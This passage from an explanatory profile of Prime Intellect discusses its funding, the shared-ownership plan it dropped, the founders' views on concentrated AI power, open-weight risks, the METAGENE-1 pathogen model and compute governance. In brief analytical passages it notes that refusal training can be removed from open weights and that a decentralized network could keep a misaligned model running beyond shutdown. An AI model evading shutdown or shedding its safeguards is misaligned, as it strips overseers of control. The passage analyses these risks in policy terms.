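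In July 2026 Prime Intellect raised $130 million in a Series A led by Radical Ventures. NVIDIA, Intel and Dell took part through their investment arms. The round valued the company at $1 billion, as SiliconANGLE's *Prime Intellect raises $130M at $1B valuation for its AI training platform* (2026) reported.

Menlo Ventures dates a Series A to 2025, but this is probably the $15 million seed extension that the research firm Sacra dates to February 2025, with Menlo among the investors. The three amounts, including the original $5.5 million, add up to $150.5 million, which matches the company's stated total of "over $150M".

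Prime Intellect also reported more than 6,000 customers and over $100 million in annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year. Sacra lists GPU rental, training, running models and sandboxes as sources of income, but gives no breakdown. A breakdown would help show how far the company has become a toolmaker, because a business that rents out other people's GPUs has to pass much of its revenue on to their owners.

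Some of the best-known customers are also investors. NVIDIA invested in the same round, as did Ramp's co-chief executive, Karim Atiyeh, who praised the spreadsheet model in the announcement.

Radical Ventures still describes the product as "decentralized infrastructure" and says it reaches up to 96% utilization across several continents. In the INTELLECT-1 report, however, utilization was 96% for machines within the United States and 83% across three continents.

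### What became of collective ownership

The last step of the founders' 2024 plan was a protocol that would let contributors jointly own the models they helped train. The company's early Wellfound profile used the slogan "Co-own intelligence". As Sacra's *Tokenized Ownership of Trained Models* explains, the appeal is that someone with a stake in a model could keep earning for as long as people used it, while someone who rents out a GPU gets paid once.

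There is no sign that the company ever launched a shared-ownership scheme, and it seems to have dropped the idea without an announcement. Its July 2026 statement of plans covers RLMs, automating AI research and models that keep learning while in use, but not shared ownership. Wellfound's November product list does not include it either.

The change in training method probably removed much of the reason for giving contributors a stake in the model. Outside contributors supplied computing power for INTELLECT-1 and INTELLECT-2 and might have received a share. INTELLECT-3 was trained on one cluster, and the company published the weights for anyone to use, which would have made a stake harder to profit from.

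The company still promotes ownership in its marketing, but now to businesses that want their own model. Its current home page is titled "Own Your Intelligence". Ramp's spreadsheet model, for example, serves Ramp's product. The 2024 plan would instead have given contributors a joint stake in a shared model.

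## What Hagemann says about control of advanced AI, and the objections

Hagemann has spoken only briefly in public about who should control advanced AI, mainly in two interviews in which he talked mostly about engineering. In the first, for The Cognitive Revolution in February 2025, the host Nathan Labenz asked both founders for a positive vision of the future. Weisser answered first, saying he wanted intelligence and computing power to become very cheap and open to everyone. He said the biggest risk was that only large states, technology giants and a few individuals would have them.

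Hagemann said he was "pretty much aligned on that". He added that advanced AI needs to be widely distributed and that the most dangerous outcome is a single superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. The machine-made transcript garbles the next sentence, so his reason is unclear. He and Weisser had already signed Prime Intellect's 2024 launch post, which similarly opposed concentrating the power to shape AI's future in a few hands.

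Later in the 2025 interview, Labenz contrasted a trillion-dollar data centre, which a government could fence off, with Bitcoin, which even the United States would struggle to shut down. Hagemann predicted that the biggest companies would also spread their chips over several sites, of perhaps 500 megawatts each, because nobody could yet power a 10-gigawatt site. He said this would be harder to control than a single location, but did not say whether he welcomed it.

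A year later, Sequoia Capital's interviewer asked what the world would look like if everything went right. Hagemann said he did not want the big labs to own all the future value of AI in every industry, and he hoped to keep entrepreneurs and other companies from getting "steamrolled". He was still worried about concentration, but this time of commercial value. Preventing that would not necessarily prevent the concentration of control, because thousands of companies could profit from their own tuned models while one lab controlled the only superintelligence.

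### What Weisser said

Weisser made the more combative statements in the 2025 interview. When Labenz asked for his "p(doom)", his estimate of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, Weisser called the concept dangerous because people quote numbers they cannot explain and then base policy on them. He expected AI's benefits to far outweigh its risks, and he thought a world government created to prevent an AI catastrophe would probably be the greater threat.

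He also said the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, would go down as one of the worst ideas for Europe. He called regulating computing power "extremely naive", saying the hardware would move to countries with looser rules. But he considered the safety testing at the leading labs reasonable, and he argued that closed models should face stricter rules than open ones because outsiders cannot inspect the closed ones.

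Weisser also answered the questions about governance and incentives. He described the shared-ownership plan as a public network, under a non-profit foundation, that even the network's founders could not stop. The company seems to have later dropped the plan.

Hagemann neither endorsed nor disputed any of this. He said he was "aligned" at the start of the conversation, before Labenz had raised p(doom) or regulation. The founders may well agree on more, but that remark does not show that Hagemann shares Weisser's opinion of the AI Act.

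### The case against open weights

"Widely distributed" could mean that many people can use AI through online services, that several independent organizations develop it, or that anyone can download a model's weights. Prime Intellect has published the weights of its INTELLECT models, and critics worry most about this form of distribution.

One reason is that nobody can recall weights once they have been downloaded, whereas a company can restrict or withdraw a hosted model if it discovers a dangerous ability. Labenz raised this problem with the founders, pointing out that the Chinese company DeepSeek had just used further training to make mid-sized open models much better at reasoning, probably beyond what their original developers would have predicted. A model could therefore pass every safety test on release and become dangerous later, once someone finds a better way to train it.

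Safeguards are also easier to remove from an open model. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can undo this with further training. A hosted service can add filters, watch for suspicious use and ban customers, but someone running a private copy can omit these measures.

Wide access then gives these unprotected models to people who want to do harm. Weisser answered that the great majority will use AI well, and that people cannot defend themselves against a powerful AI without one of their own. But if a billion people had access and one in a million wanted to cause mass harm, that would still be a thousand people. Defence can also be much slower than attack. In a pandemic, an AI might help design a vaccine within days, but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it.

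Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, add a concern about shutting models down. Running an open model at scale still takes expensive chips, usually in data centres, where governments can intervene. If a network of volunteers trained and ran a model without any central coordinator, it might be impossible to shut down, even if the model turned out to be misaligned (pursuing goals its developers did not intend). When they wrote, no training network, including INTELLECT-2, had reached that point.

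In 2025, Labenz thought society was protected mainly because the available models were not very powerful. That protection has since weakened, as Prime Intellect's rewrite of its coding agent with Z.ai's model shows.

### Is concentration the greater danger?

The best reply to these objections is that closed models also carry a catastrophic risk. A lab's safeguards restrain its customers but not the lab itself or a government that takes it over. If one organization had a superintelligence and nobody else had anything comparable, no one could correct its mistakes or resist its abuses. Kryś and colleagues accept that wider access could help protect individuals and countries from losing economic and political power.

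Hagemann's worst case, however, is a single superintelligence, and several competing closed labs could prevent that without giving the weights to everyone, as long as none of them pulled far ahead or joined forces with the others. His stated argument is therefore stronger against monopoly than for open release. Weisser came closer to explaining why competing closed labs would not be enough when he said that the leading labs seek power and have co-opted people who campaign for AI safety, but he gave no details that a listener could check.

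It is also unclear how much power open weights distribute. According to AI Engineer's profile of Weisser, he thinks access to weights means little while a handful of companies control the infrastructure for improving models. Their control of the chips needed to run models limits the value of open weights in the same way. High costs make it harder for a criminal to run thousands of copies of an advanced model, but they also keep ordinary users from matching a large company.

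Which danger is greater probably depends on the kind of harm. Wide access is much easier to defend in software security, where a model that finds a flaw can often help to fix it, than in areas where one person could kill many people before anyone had time to respond. Without taking a side on decentralization, Kryś and colleagues recommend judging it by "marginal risk", the harm it makes possible beyond what people can already do with existing technology. That test could favour releasing one model's weights and withholding another's.

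### METAGENE-1 as a test case

Hagemann helped build a model that shows how such a decision can work. *METAGENE-1* (Liu, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for detecting pathogens in wastewater. He is the third of its seven authors, who came from the University of Southern California, Prime Intellect and the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project that looks for new pathogens in sewage. According to Weisser, the outside partners did the research, while Prime Intellect supplied computing power and helped train the model.

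Sewage contains genetic material from people and the microbes they carry, so a new disease may show up there before doctors notice it. METAGENE-1 has 7 billion parameters and works much like a language model, but predicts the next piece of a DNA or RNA sequence. It was trained on more than 1.5 trillion base pairs, the letters of the genetic code, largely from wastewater in California and Missouri. Standard software could not match 41% of the sequence fragments to any known organism.

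For the main test, the team gave the model 1,600 labelled examples per dataset, then had it separate fragments of human-infecting viruses from other fragments. It averaged 93.0 on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, while the best competing model averaged 87.9. The team had identified the viral fragments by matching them to databases of known viruses, so the test did not measure how well the model recognizes new viruses.

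A second test treated a fragment as an anomaly if the model predicted it poorly. This separated wastewater fragments from human, mouse and random sequences, with scores of 0.91 to 0.94 out of 1. The results are promising for an early study, but they do not show that METAGENE-1 would detect the next pandemic virus, because a new virus might resemble the other sequences in sewage much more than mouse DNA does.

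Liu and colleagues considered the risk of misuse before releasing METAGENE-1's weights. They warned that such models, especially larger ones, could help someone design harmful genetic sequences. They judged the risk from METAGENE-1 itself minimal, because they had built it to analyse short fragments and it cannot follow complex instructions as a chatbot can. They committed to thorough safety evaluations before openly releasing more capable versions.

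As a co-author, Hagemann shares that commitment. It is more cautious than a general preference for openness, because an evaluation is useful only if a bad result can stop the release. Labenz introduced METAGENE-1 to his listeners as incapable, by design, of generating new pathogens, but Liu and colleagues more carefully said only that its design limits such uses.

METAGENE-1 supports part of the founders' case, because a university group, a wastewater project and a startup built a useful defensive tool without a leading AI lab. Weisser appears to have put the computing cost at only $20,000 to $30,000, which fits the size of the model and its training data. But the project didn't test decentralized training, because it used four connected machines and ordinary data parallelism.

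It also barely addresses the safety of releasing general-purpose models, which are useful because they can do many things. Labenz asked Hagemann about a possible compromise, in which developers of a mixture-of-experts model could confine its knowledge of virology to one part and leave that part out of the public version. Hagemann thought this was possible but would probably produce a worse model than letting the system organize itself. He said the experts do not naturally divide up by subject, which he called "unfortunate" for interpretability research, the study of how models work internally.

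### Can decentralized training weaken compute governance?

Compute governance means regulating AI through the chips and data centres needed to train and run it. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) summarizes its appeal: computing power is detectable and measurable, governments can deny people access to it, and only a few companies supply the hardware. The paper presents decentralized training as a direct attack on this bottleneck.

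Hagemann's forecast that large projects would spread over many sites was partly right. Kryś and colleagues report that OpenAI and Google had already used several data centres to train GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* gives the same reason for spreading out as Hagemann did: it is hard to find enough power in one place. But individual sites are outgrowing his estimate of 500 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* cites plans by xAI and OpenAI for sites of more than a gigawatt each. Epoch AI finds a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites feasible, but expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

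More sites do not necessarily make regulation much harder, either. If one company owns them all, the government still knows whom to hold responsible, and each site is too large to overlook. Training over the internet on machines with many different owners is harder to regulate.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest decentralized training runs had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. The computation used in the largest decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. If both rates continued, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI considers this unlikely within the decade. It expects better compression to solve most of the bandwidth problem, but doubts that decentralized projects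 can gather enough chips.

Growth already shows signs of slowing. The eightfold increase from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B, which was still in training when Epoch AI wrote, took more than a year. That is well below 20-fold a year, although two models are not enough to establish a trend.

Decentralized training could matter to regulators long before it reaches the scale of the largest models, because some legal thresholds are far below that scale. The table compares two of these thresholds with past training runs and with Epoch AI's estimates of what larger networks could do.

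| Training run or legal threshold | Operations |
|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| EU AI Act threshold for extra safety duties | 10²⁵ |
| 100 days at the peak speed of Folding@home, a volunteer science project | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Threshold in California's SB 53, a state AI safety law | 10²⁶ |
| A network with as much invested in it as Bitcoin's | 3 × 10²⁷ |

Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the computation that would trigger the EU's extra duties. A volunteer project as large as Folding@home at its peak could pass that threshold but not California's. The Bitcoin comparison is much more speculative because it assumes people would invest about $30 billion in AI hardware for a shared network.

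In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) is more worried than Epoch AI, partly because the paper considers a well-funded developer rather than a network of volunteers, so gathering enough chips is mainly a question of money. Rahman's simulation suggests that distributed training could undermine rules that depend on spotting large clusters, though its cost rises steeply with scale. Rahman recommends closer tracking of chips, financial investigations, support for whistleblowers and broader registration rules for computing clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also warns that large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade if distributed training methods keep improving.

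This evidence does not justify Weisser's dismissal of compute regulation as naive. Rules based only on data centre size may well become less effective, but decentralized training still needs enormous numbers of chips, so Kryś and colleagues expect export controls on chips to remain relevant.

They also expect the largest companies to stay ahead, because those companies can adopt any useful decentralized method themselves. Google DeepMind (2026) already promotes its latest version of DiLoCo as a way to use spare chips wherever they are. Decentralized training could therefore make smaller models harder to regulate without reducing the lead of the biggest labs, and the concentration of power that Hagemann fears would remain.
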